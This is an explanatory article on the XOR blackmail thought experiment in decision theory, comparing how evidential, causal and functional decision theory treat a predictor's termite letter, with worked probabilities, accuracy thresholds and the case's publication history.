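# XOR blackmail and retro blackmail in decision theory

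## Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain about the facts. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money only if either her house has termites or she will pay, but not both. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) Paying does nothing to prevent or remove termites, yet one of the leading theories of rational choice implies that she should pay, and philosophers disagree about whether this refutes the theory. Retro blackmail is a separate case that involves a real threat and is used as an objection to a rival theory.

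Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) have been the main rival theories since the 1970s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed functional decision theory (FDT) much more recently.

### Expected utility

In all three theories, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by probability. If utility is money, a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000 counts as a loss of $100,000.

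The probabilities in this average have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. He needs the probability of passing *if* he studies and the probability of passing *if* he does not. Nearly all the disagreement between the three theories is about what that "if" means.

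Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the common core like this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of o, x is what the agent has observed so far, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where she does a. The theories differ in how they construct that scenario.

### Three ways to imagine an act

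Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer that favours theories like FDT, compares two sentences about the Kennedy assassination that illustrate the oldest of these differences. "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is true only if a second gunman was waiting. To evaluate the first sentence, one accepts that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy and adjusts one's other beliefs to fit. To evaluate the second, one keeps history as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision, and works out what follows.

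EDT treats the agent's own act as news. Write V for the utility she ends up with, E for an expectation, Obs for her observation and Act for what she does. She should then choose the act a that maximises

E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

In words, the agent takes everything she has observed, supposes she now learns that she does a, and asks how well off she should expect to be. This is conditioning on the act. The best act by this measure is the one she would consider the best news to learn she does. Conditioning keeps every correlation between her act and the rest of the world, whatever its source. It is undefined for an act to which she gives probability zero, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave such acts out of the comparison.

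CDT replaces the news with an intervention. The agent maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the "do" operator, which sets the act to a, recomputes whatever the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. To use it, the agent needs a graph G of what causes what, as well as a set of probabilities P. If her act correlates with something only because both have a common cause, the intervention removes the correlation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) complains that decision theorists tend to use such graphs as heuristic devices rather than as formal mathematical objects. This matters little for the cases below, because any version of CDT on which the act has no influence over an earlier prediction gives the same verdicts.

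FDT keeps the intervention and moves it. The agent maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT(P, G, x) stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x. She therefore asks what the world would be like if this procedure output a, rather than if her physical action were a. Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

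This makes a difference when something besides her body depends on the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 because they compute the same sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that two things vary together because both depend on the same procedure. An accurate predictor of the agent stands in this relation to her, since it must somehow work out what her procedure will yield. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, does not count, because a green casing on one would not have changed the colour of the other.

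Functional decision theory requires the agent to imagine her decision procedure giving different outputs. But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one possible output, so imagining another is imagining a logical impossibility, much like imagining that 6288 and 1048 have a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they require the agent to already have a graph of the dependencies. They write that how she could work out that graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Many philosophers are unpersuaded for this and other reasons. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining attention in academic philosophy.

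### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take B alone or both boxes. Before she chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecasts her choice, puts the million in B if and only if the forecast is that she will take B alone, and leaves.

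| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential agent calculates her expected payoff conditional on each act. Given that she takes B alone, the probability that B is full is 0.99, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the probability is 0.01, so she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only B. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-box figure, which must be a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum in their discussion of FDT.) With these prizes, and a predictor equally reliable about both choices, she would take one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

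Let q be a causal agent's probability that B is full. The contents of B are already in place and her choice cannot affect them, so neither intervention changes q. Taking B alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she takes both. Since the predictor can follow this reasoning, the agent will usually find B empty.

A functional agent treats the prediction as depending on the output of her decision procedure, so the prediction changes with her choice in the scenarios she compares. B is full with probability 0.99 if the procedure outputs "one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "both". Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

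Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports that after more than 50 years of debate between one-boxers and two-boxers, no consensus is in sight. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers can ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside B and wants the best for her. The friend would advise her to take both boxes whether B is empty or full, so she knows what good advice would be without hearing it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject holding the contents of B constant while the choice varies, as this argument does. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336.

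The evidential and functional agents do the same arithmetic here, but possibly for different reasons. A variant from *Cheating Death in Damascus* helps to distinguish them. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that the predictor uses only eye colour. The prediction then doesn't depend on the agent's procedure, so a functional agent takes both boxes. An evidential agent who knows her eye colour also takes both, since she learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice. But suppose she doesn't know her eye colour, and people with other eye colours mostly take one box. Taking one box is now evidence that her eyes are not blue, and hence that B is full, so she takes one box if she has no better evidence. The functional agent still takes both. She is swayed in the original problem by the predictor's understanding of how she decides, and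 a correlation without that link doesn't affect her choice.

### Observations and policies

The formulas for CDT and FDT also differ in how they treat the agent's observation. EDT and CDT both condition on it, so Obs = x appears after the bar in their formulas. In FDT, the observation appears only as an input to the procedure. This difference doesn't show in Newcomb's problem because the agent learns nothing relevant before she chooses.

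In a version of the problem due to Gary Drescher, box B is transparent too. The predictor fills B if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees the million. If she updates, she revises her beliefs in light of what she sees and evaluates her acts by the revised beliefs. She is then certain that B is full, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and leaving A behind is worth $1,000,000. So evidential and causal agents both take the two boxes. A predictor who knows this leaves B empty, so such agents hardly ever see the million.

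The alternative is to evaluate policies, which are rules that assign an act to each observation the agent might make, for instance "leave A if B is full, take both if B is empty". Before she has looked, and with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, that policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy of taking both whatever she sees is worth $11,000. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best beforehand, so she leaves the $1,000 on the table even when she can see the million. Soares and Benja Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), argue that agents who choose in this way do at least as well as those who update. The policies they choose from always include the one an updating agent would follow, and sometimes include a better one that an updating agent cannot follow.

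An agent who compares whole policies instead of acts, but still treats "B is full" as settled, will find that taking both comes out $1,000 ahead, just as before. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point: to act as she would have committed herself to act, the agent must choose a decision rule and also stop conditioning on what she has observed. On the same analysis, FDT combines updatelessness with an unusual notion of causation. An agent can be updateless without adopting that notion, since the mathematics allows an evidentialist to condition on policies before any observation comes in. It will matter later which of FDT's two parts is responsible for a given verdict.

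### Lewis's charge

The best-known complaint against EDT is that it fails to distinguish making things better from receiving good news. At the opening of *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988), David Lewis wrote that the evidential theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news", by which he meant acting to get good news about matters the agent cannot control. He had Newcomb's problem in mind. In his view, an agent who takes only one box gives up $1,000 for a welcome sign about the contents of B, which the choice does not affect.

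In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) trace the charge against EDT to the difference between its formula and CDT's. Let K be a full description of everything the agent's act does not causally influence. CDT weighs each possible K by its unconditional probability, Pr(K). EDT weighs it by Pr(K | A), its probability given the act A, so an act can score well merely because it is evidence of a favorable K. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that there is something to say for EDT's weighting, though it may look like a mistake. If the agent wants to know how well she will do by performing A, only the worlds in which she performs A matter, and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K in those worlds.

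They think Lewis was right about EDT but picked a poor case to show it. The correct choice in Newcomb's problem is itself in dispute, so a one-boxer will not take EDT's verdict as evidence of a flaw. The more interesting difficulty is that FDT also has the agent take one box, but not for the sake of the news. FDT's formula has the same form as CDT's, with plain probabilities for whatever lies outside the agent's influence, but FDT counts an accurate prediction as something the output of her procedure does influence. A causal decision theorist may well reply that there is no such influence and that FDT rests on bad metaphysics. That objection is serious (and Levinstein, as a co-author of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, is hardly neutral on it), but it is different from Lewis's.

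A fair test of the charge would need an act that CDT and FDT both count against, and whose only merit is as evidence of a good outcome. Isaacs and Levinstein offer their own case, but they accept that the termite letter also supports the charge, because causal and functional agents refuse to pay while the evidential agent sends the money.

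## The letter and the conditions under which it is sent

In the wording that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true, but a greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out. The predictor drafts a letter to her, stating that it knows about the termites and has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

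(i) she has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when the letter comes;

(ii) she has termites, and she will not pay when the letter comes.

The predictor then forecasts whether the agent would pay on receiving the letter, and sends it if and only if (i) or (ii) is true. If the agent receives the letter, should she pay?

The words "exactly one" are redundant here, since (i) and (ii) can't both be true. The exclusive "or" in the name comes from a shorter version of the rule, in which the predictor writes if she has termites or would pay, but not both.

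Let p be the probability of termites before any letter comes, L the loss from termites, c the sum the predictor asks for, and r the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares give no value for p. The examples below use p = 10%, L = $1,000,000, c = $1,000 and, unless stated otherwise, a predictor who is always right.

### Who gets the letter

Here, a payer is an agent who would pay on receiving the letter, and a refuser is one who would not. The predictor sends the letter to a payer if she has no termites, since (i) is then true, but not if she has termites, since neither (i) nor (ii) is then true. The predictor sends it to a refuser only if she has termites, since (ii) is then true.

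Here is what happens to 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers when a tenth of the houses in each group have termites.

| | Letter, termites | Letter, no termites | No letter, termites | No letter, no termites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 0 | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Refusers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Each group has 100 houses with termites, but the groups differ in who receives the predictor's letter. A recipient who knows that she is a payer can take the letter as proof that her house has no termites, and one who knows that she is a refuser can take it as proof that her house does.

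Soares describes the same pattern in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published on its blog. He says the agent's choice determines which pair of combinations is possible, and therefore whether she gets a letter, but not how likely she is to have termites.

The correspondent suspected that the case contradicts itself if the predictor is perfect. Someone who receives the letter and refuses to pay must have termites. If she paid instead, she would have to be free of them, so she seems able to get rid of the termites by changing her mind. Soares agrees that she can make some combinations impossible, but he thinks this is true of every decision, since a deterministic agent can only ever take one of the acts she considers. He denies that this gives her any power over the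 termites. To make its forecast, the predictor has to consider what she would do if she received the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse, it cannot honestly send the letter to such a house, so she will never be in that position.

This defence of the case's consistency seems right, because neither row of the table contains a contradiction. The puzzle comes from holding the letter fixed while moving from one row to the other.

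### What happens if a condition is dropped

Suppose the sender is a swindler who posts the same letter to every house in town. A recipient's probability of termites stays at 10% whether she pays or not, so even an evidential agent keeps her money. But she doesn't need to be certain that the sender is honest to have reason to pay. If she thinks it equally likely that the sender follows the rule and that the sender writes to everyone, her probability of termites is about 18% given that she refuses and about 5% given that she pays. With $1,000,000 at stake, that difference is worth far more to her than $1,000.

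Honesty also prevents the predictor from writing to payers who have termites. It does not, by itself, oblige the predictor to write whenever the statement in the letter would be true. Yudkowsky, writing as EY on the forum LessWrong, gives a version in which the predictor is completely honest but hasn't committed itself to writing in every such case. It can check which evidential agents have no termites and can afford the $1,000, and write to all of them. It has no immediate reason to write to refusers, though Yudkowsky suggests that it might write to some who have termites to build its credibility with payers. In this version, a refuser who gets no letter can't conclude that her house has no termites. A recipient can still draw the same inferences as before, so she faces the same choice.

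The predictor must also not have caused the infestation. The 2017 wording leaves this implicit, since the predictor only learns whether the rumour is true, while Yudkowsky's version of the letter includes the assurance "I didn't put it there". Without this condition, the theories may give different verdicts. If the predictor released termites into the house of everyone it expected to refuse, regardless of what it stood to gain, a functional agent would have a reason to pay, because the infestation would depend on a forecast of her decision procedure. A causal agent would still refuse, since the presence or absence of termites would already be settled when she read the letter. If the predictor instead waited for her answer and released termites only after a refusal, the causal agent would pay too.

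The predictor forecasts how she *would* respond if the letter came. The rule wouldn't work if it depended on whether she will in fact pay. The predictor would then have to write if and only if exactly one of "she has termites" and "she will in fact pay" is true. It can't follow this rule if she has termites and would pay on receiving the letter. If it writes, she pays, both statements are true, and it should not have written. If it doesn't write, she doesn't pay, only the first is true, and it should have written. If the same payer has no termites, the predictor can follow the rule either by writing or by staying silent. A forecast of what she would do on receiving the letter avoids both problems because it is the same whether or not the letter is sent.

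The agent must know how the blackmail works. An evidential agent relies on her own probabilities, so a predictor who followed the rule in secret and just asked her for $1,000 would get nothing. She must also be unable to find out about the termites before she replies. If she could check under the floorboards first, and there were at least a slight chance that the predictor errs, she would refuse whatever she found, because paying could give her no further evidence about the house. The predictor would foresee this and treat her as a refuser.

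Yudkowsky and Soares say they assume perfect accuracy only to keep the exposition simple. In his exchange with the correspondent, Soares says that 99% accuracy would do, and that 51% probably would if termites cost enough more than the payment. Both claims hold for the sums used here. At 99%, the probability of termites for someone who has received the letter is about 0.1% if she pays and 92% if she refuses. At 51%, the figures are 9.6% and 10.4%. An evidential agent values that small difference at about $7,200, so she still pays. However, a fallible predictor can't guarantee that its letter is true, only that it has followed its best forecast.

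### An agent who tosses a coin

In *XOR Blackmail*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, Melas Kyriazi (2023) considers an agent who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pay. The probability of termites is again 10%, but they cost 100 and the predictor asks for 10. Whether the letter comes depends on both the termites and the coin toss, so the predictor must be able to foresee the toss.

Before any letter arrives, the agent's expected payoff if the coin tells her to pay is

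0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × (−10) = −19

because she loses 100 if she has termites and otherwise gets the letter and pays 10. If the coin tells her not to pay, she loses only what the termites cost her, which is 0.1 × (−100) = −10 in expectation. So she should hope for "don't pay". Once she has the letter, the comparison is reversed. If the coin then tells her to pay, she has no termites and loses 10, and if it tells her to refuse, she has termites and loses 100.

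Out of 1,000 such agents, the predictor writes to the 450 who have no termites and whose coins will fall on "pay", and to the 50 who have termites and whose coins will fall on "don't pay". Since 50 of the 500 recipients have termites, a recipient who has not yet tossed her coin has a 10% probability of termites, the same as before the letter came. Once she tosses the coin, she knows for certain whether she has them.

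It is strange to learn about termites from a coin toss, since the two are independent among all 1,000 agents. Of the 500 who pay if asked, 50 have termites, and so do 50 of the 500 who refuse. The correlation exists only among the recipients, because the predictor chose them based on both the toss and the termites. Statisticians call this a selection effect. The case of payers and refusers works in the same way, but there it is easier to suppose that a person's character has some deeper link to the state of her house.

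If the predictor could not foresee the toss, it would be right only half the time. Its letters would then provide no evidence about termites, whether or not the recipient paid. An honest predictor could not send the letter, since it would not know whether the statement in it was true.

### From a company scandal to termites

Soares and Fallenstein published the first version, which involves a corporate scandal rather than termites, in a MIRI technical report in 2014. It appears again in the extended text of 2015, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, under the name "evidential blackmail". The agent is an artificial intelligence that has grown rich on the stock market. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company in which it has invested, and it thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him out and cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's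 source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is none and the agent will pay $100 million when asked, or if there is one and the agent will refuse, the researcher sends a message that asks for the money and explains the whole procedure.

The rule is the same as in the termite case, and access to the source code makes the forecast's accuracy easier to believe. But the researcher asks for two thirds of the possible loss, whereas the termite predictor asks for a thousandth. A paying agent would get the message 99.6% of the time and hand over $100 million each time, because of an expected loss of $600,000.

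With these sums, the original version also depends much more on the researcher's accuracy. Scandals are so rare that if the researcher were right only 99% of the time, an agent who received the message and refused would face just a 28% chance of a scandal. An evidential agent would accept that expected loss of about $43 million rather than pay $100 million. The researcher would need to be right about 99.8% of the time to get the money. Soares's remark that a predictor could manage with 51% accuracy therefore holds for the termite version but not for the scandal version, so the later termite version is the better test of how an evidential agent treats an ordinary, fallible forecast.

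The termite story and the name "XOR blackmail" date from 2017. MIRI's blog post *New paper*, published on 18 March that year, announced *Cheating Death in Damascus* and described XOR blackmail as a new decision problem. Only the story and the name were new, however. The version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* for the Formal Epistemology Workshop, held in Seattle that May, credits the case to Soares and Fallenstein in a footnote, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit them too. In the same footnote, Soares and Levinstein explain that they prefer the case to the older smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The smoking lesion requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and evidentialists have a standard reply to it that Soares and Levinstein think fails against the letter.

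According to an update to MIRI's post, *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by 25 November 2019. It appeared in the May 2020 issue, with Levinstein's name now first. The 2017 abstract described both EDT and CDT as facing "fatal counterexamples", and the journal version softened this slightly by dropping the word "fatal".

### Is it blackmail?

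In the LessWrong text that he signs as EY, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the case isn't what people normally understand by blackmail. A blackmailer threatens to do something harmful, such as revealing a secret, unless the victim pays. The predictor threatens nothing. It did not bring the termites and will not remove them, and it will do nothing further to the homeowner whichever way she answers. (Soares and Fallenstein's paper also contains two cases with a real threat, counterfactual blackmail and retro blackmail, where the word fits much better.)

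The name does capture something about how an evidential agent responds, since she pays as though the predictor could hurt her for refusing, and most of the literature uses it. But it can mislead, because refusing to pay does not make her any less likely to have termites and saves her only the $1,000. People often defend refusing to pay actual blackmailers on the different ground that a known refuser is not worth threatening and so escapes the harm. Yudkowsky points out that a refuser may even gain from the predictor's letters, because she receives one only if she has termites, and so gets a free warning.

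## Why an evidential agent pays and what this costs it

Among people who receive the predictor's letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and have a sound house, while those who refuse keep the $1,000 and have termites. An evidential agent who receives the letter pays because she would clearly rather turn out to be one of the payers.

### The calculation with the letter in hand

EDT tells her to choose the act a with the highest value of E(V | Obs = letter, Act = a). She can lose only two things here, the termite damage L and the payment c, so for each act she needs just one probability. Let T stand for "the house has termites". Then

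E(V | letter, pay) = −c − P(T | letter, pay) × L

E(V | letter, refuse) = −P(T | letter, refuse) × L

If the predictor is perfect, P(T | letter, pay) is 0 and P(T | letter, refuse) is 1. Paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so she pays.

The predictor could ask for far more. If the predictor is perfect, an evidential agent compares −c with −L, so she would pay any sum below L, even $999,999. The prior probability p does not affect this comparison. If only one house in a million had termites, her expected loss from termites before the letter would be $1, and she would still pay $999,999 when it came.

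How likely she thought she was to pay makes no difference either. If she gave herself a 20% chance of paying, the predictor would write with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the letter would raise her probability of termites from 10% to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. If she gave herself an 80% chance, the letter would lower it to about 2.7%. So the letter is bad news if she expected to refuse and good news if she expected to pay. But in both cases, once she has the letter, her probability of termites is 0 conditional on paying and 1 conditional on refusing.

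For an evidential agent, paying is worth $999,000 more than refusing, because it causes a loss of $1,000 but indicates a gain of $1,000,000. In Isaacs and Levinstein's notation, the termites belong to K, the facts her act doesn't causally influence. The whole gain comes from weighting those facts by Pr(K | A).

### Where the correlation comes from

Willingness to pay is correlated with whether a house has termites only among homeowners who get the letter, not among homeowners in general. The same was true of the agents who tossed coins.

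Melas Kyriazi draws the case as a graph with one arrow from termites to the letter and another from the agent's policy to the letter. No arrow connects termites and policy, so the letter is a common effect of two independent causes. Statisticians call this a collider. Learning that a common effect has occurred can make its causes dependent, because some combinations of them would not have produced it.

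The same thing happens with restaurants. Suppose half the restaurants that open in a city are on busy streets and, independently, half serve good food. Out of 100 restaurants, 25 have both advantages, 25 have only the busy street, 25 have only the good food, and 25 have neither and soon close. Among the 75 that remain, all 25 on quiet streets serve good food, but only 25 of the 50 on busy streets do. A visitor is therefore more likely to find good food on a quiet street, but an owner who moved his restaurant to one would not improve its food.

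Bankruptcy removes one of the four combinations here, so the correlation is imperfect, whereas the predictor's rule removes two and makes the correlation among recipients perfect.

Critics of EDT would say that the homeowner is in the owner's position but reasons like the visitor. The comparison is a little unfair to EDT, though. The owner can taste his own food, and once he knows how good it is, moving gives him no further evidence about it, so even an evidential owner would stay where he was. The homeowner can't look under her floorboards. (Whether her knowledge of her own motives could do the same job as the owner's tasting is the question behind the "tickle defence" of EDT.)

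### The cost before any letter arrives

Before anyone knows whether the predictor will write, both payers and refusers can expect to bear the damage if they have termites. A payer can also expect to lose c if she doesn't have termites, because that is when she receives the letter.

| | Loss with termites (10%) | Loss without termites (90%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $100,900 |
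| Refuser | $1,000,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

A payer's expected loss is pL + (1 − p)c, and a refuser's is pL. The payer's is larger by (1 − p)c, which is $900 in the running example. The payer never does better than the refuser, whatever the state of her house.

The $900 is less than 1% of what both of them already expect to lose, but the cost grows with the demand. If the predictor asked for $999,999, a payer's expected loss would be $999,999.10. Her willingness to pay would have turned a one-in-ten risk of losing a million dollars into a near certainty of losing about that much.

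The sums in the original scandal version come closer to this extreme. There, an agent that would pay expects to lose

0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

while one that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million. It helps to compare this with insurance. Before any message came, full cover against the scandal would be worth at most $0.6 million to the agent, and it would turn down a policy that cost $1 million. When the message comes it pays $100 million and gets no cover at all. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls the payment "a needless loss of $100 million".

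EDT takes these costs into account, and before the homeowner hears from the predictor, it ranks being a refuser above being a payer. As in the coin example, the ranking reverses once she conditions on the letter, because this excludes the 90% of refusers who have sound houses and receive no letter. Refusing ranked higher because of their outcomes.

### How the predictor profits

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that evidential agents are "systematically exploitable". They say a competent predictor can take money from such an agent just by presenting her with cleverly made good news.

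Out of 1,000 payers, the 900 with sound houses send the predictor $1,000 each, for a total of $900,000, and the 100 with termites pay nothing. So the predictor takes money only from people without termites, who pay because they fear they have them. LessWrong's *Termite dilemma* points out another advantage for the predictor, which is that the victim's payment makes its statement true.

The term "money pump" usually means a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns her to her starting point with less money and can then begin again. XOR blackmail doesn't fit this definition, because after paying a perfect predictor, the homeowner is certain that she has no termites, so the predictor can't use the same worry on her twice. It would need a new rumour each time, about the roof or the drains, for example. Ten independent worries of this kind, each with a 10% chance of being justified,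 would cost a payer $9,000 in expectation.

She pays the predictor because paying is itself evidence that she has no termites, not because she is buying information. Suppose that before any letter came, an inspector offered to tell her for $1,000 whether she had termites, and that she could do nothing about them either way. Under EDT, she would decline. Hiring the inspector is no evidence about the house, so her probability of termites, averaged over his possible reports, would stay at 10%, and she would be $1,000 poorer.

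Recipients who pay always end up better off than recipients who refuse, so an evidentialist may object to the word "exploitation". But the predictor guarantees this difference by choosing whom to write to. The complaint against EDT is about the agent's prospects before the predictor chooses, and at that point her willingness to pay costs her money on average and gains her nothing.

### A predictor who makes mistakes

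So far the predictor has been perfect, which is unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the fallible predictor to the reader as a trivial exercise, but working through it shows how much of the argument depends on perfect prediction.

Suppose that the predictor always knows whether the house has termites, but forecasts the agent's response correctly only with probability r. Assume also that r is the same for payers and refusers, and that its errors have nothing to do with the termites. A payer with termites now gets a letter if the predictor mistakes her for a refuser, which has probability 1 − r. A payer without termites gets one if the predictor judges her correctly, which has probability r. For refusers it is the other way round. Bayes' theorem then gives

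P(T | letter, pay) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

P(T | letter, refuse) = pr / [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

With r = 90% and p = 10%, 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers divide up like this:

| | Letter, termites | Letter, no termites | No letter, termites | No letter, no termites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 10 | 810 | 90 | 90 |
| Refusers | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 |

Among people who get a letter, 10 of the 820 who pay have termites (about 1.2%), compared with 90 of the 180 who refuse (50%). An evidential agent who gets the letter therefore expects to lose about $13,200 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses. So she pays, and she would pay any demand up to about $488,000.

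Before any letter arrives, a payer expects to lose $100,820, since she gets a letter 82% of the time, and a refuser still expects to lose $100,000. The predictor's mistakes slightly reduce a payer's expected loss. They also mean that 10 of the people who pay have termites anyway and lose $1,001,000 each.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

An evidential agent pays as long as the difference that refusing makes to her probability of termites, multiplied by L, is greater than c. Subtracting one of the formulas above from the other gives that difference as

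p(1 − p)(2r − 1) / {[p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r] × [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]}

At r = 50% this is zero, as it should be, since the forecast is then no better than a coin toss. When r is only just above 50%, each of the square brackets is close to 1/2, so their product is close to 1/4 and the whole expression is close to 4p(1 − p)(2r − 1). Setting this equal to c/L and solving for r gives the break-even accuracy:

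r ≈ 1/2 + c / [8p(1 − p)L]

In the running example, the break-even accuracy is 0.5 + 1,000/720,000, or about 50.14%. An evidential agent will pay any predictor more accurate than this. At the break-even point, her probability of termites is about 10.05% if she refuses and 9.95% if she pays, so she gives up $1,000 for evidence that lowers this probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

The approximation works when the demand is small compared with the expected loss pL. If only one house in a thousand had termites, the two would be equal, and the exact expression would give a break-even accuracy of about 62%. In the scandal version, the demand is more than 160 times the expected loss, so the researcher's break-even accuracy is close to 100%.

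These figures assume that the predictor can tell payers from refusers, which a good overall record doesn't guarantee. Suppose 95% of people in a town would pay, and a predictor forecasts "she will pay" for everybody. It is right 95% of the time, but it writes to every house without termites and to no others. A recipient therefore knows that she has no termites whether or not she pays, so an evidential agent keeps her money.

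The assumption that errors are independent of termites matters too. Suppose the predictor is right about 95% of people in sound houses but wrong about everyone in an infested house. With p = 10%, it is right 85.5% of the time overall. Every payer with termites now receives a letter, because the predictor expects her to refuse, and no refuser with termites receives one. A recipient who refuses therefore certainly has a sound house, while one who pays has about a 10.5% chance of termites. An evidential agent would now refuse, and would even pay something for the chance to refuse. In general, refusing is bad news only if the predictor's accuracies for infested and sound houses sum to more than 100%.

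With those qualifications, the termite case does not need a perfect predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls it a common misconception that problems like Newcomb's need one. Its example is an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. The termite case requires much less accuracy than that.

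Isaacs and Levinstein regard the case's "exotic predictor" as a drawback. Low accuracy removes only part of this worry. Guessing other people's responses correctly 51 times in 100 is not exotic, but it is harder to imagine a sender who finds out about the termites, faithfully follows such a peculiar rule, and convinces the recipient that it has done so. Those assumptions, however, concern the sender's knowledge and honesty, not an extraordinary ability to predict choices.

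Paying also looks less sensible when the predictor is fallible. With a perfect predictor, nobody who receives the letter and refuses to pay has a sound house, so refusing can seem reckless. At 90% accuracy, half of the recipients who refuse have sound houses. At 50.14%, nearly nine in ten do, and just above that accuracy EDT still recommends paying.

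## Why causal and functional agents refuse

Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay the $1,000, however accurate the predictor is. They use different calculations, and they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid.

### The causal agent's calculation

*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a causal graph for the letter. Whether the predictor writes depends on whether the house has termites and whether the agent is predisposed to pay. The letter and her predisposition influence her act, and the act and the termites determine her payoff. No arrow leads from the act back to the letter, the predisposition or the termites.

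On this graph, an evidential agent's act is a sign of her predisposition, and once she knows that the letter has come, her predisposition is a sign of whether she has termites. Using the do operator to set the act to "pay" cuts the arrow from predisposition to act, so the imagined payment is no longer evidence about her predisposition. It therefore gives no evidence about termites either, and changes only her payoff.

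Let q be the causal agent's probability of termites after she has read the letter. Then

E(V | do(pay), letter) = −c − qL

E(V | do(refuse), letter) = −qL

Refusing is better by c, whatever q is.

| Her probability of termites (q) | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $101,000 | $100,000 |
| 100% | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor is perfect, a causal agent who understands her own theory will be in the last row. She expects to refuse, and she knows that the predictor writes to refusers only if they have termites. So when the letter arrives, she is certain she will lose $1,000,000. She still refuses, because paying would only raise the loss to $1,001,000. She would refuse to pay even one dollar for the same reason.

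Yudkowsky and Soares use the prior probability p where their own formula for CDT, which conditions on the letter, requires q. This doesn't change the result, because the probability cancels when the two options are compared. It would also cancel in the original scandal version. An agent certain of the scandal would lose $150 million by refusing and $250 million by paying, so it would keep its $100 million.

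### The functional agent's calculation

The functional agent's graph is much the same, but her decision procedure replaces her predisposition. The procedure appears as two nodes, one for its output if she sees the letter and one for its output if no letter comes. The predictor's forecast depends on the first node. The forecast and the termites determine whether the letter comes, which determines which output controls her act. Neither node has an arrow to the termites.

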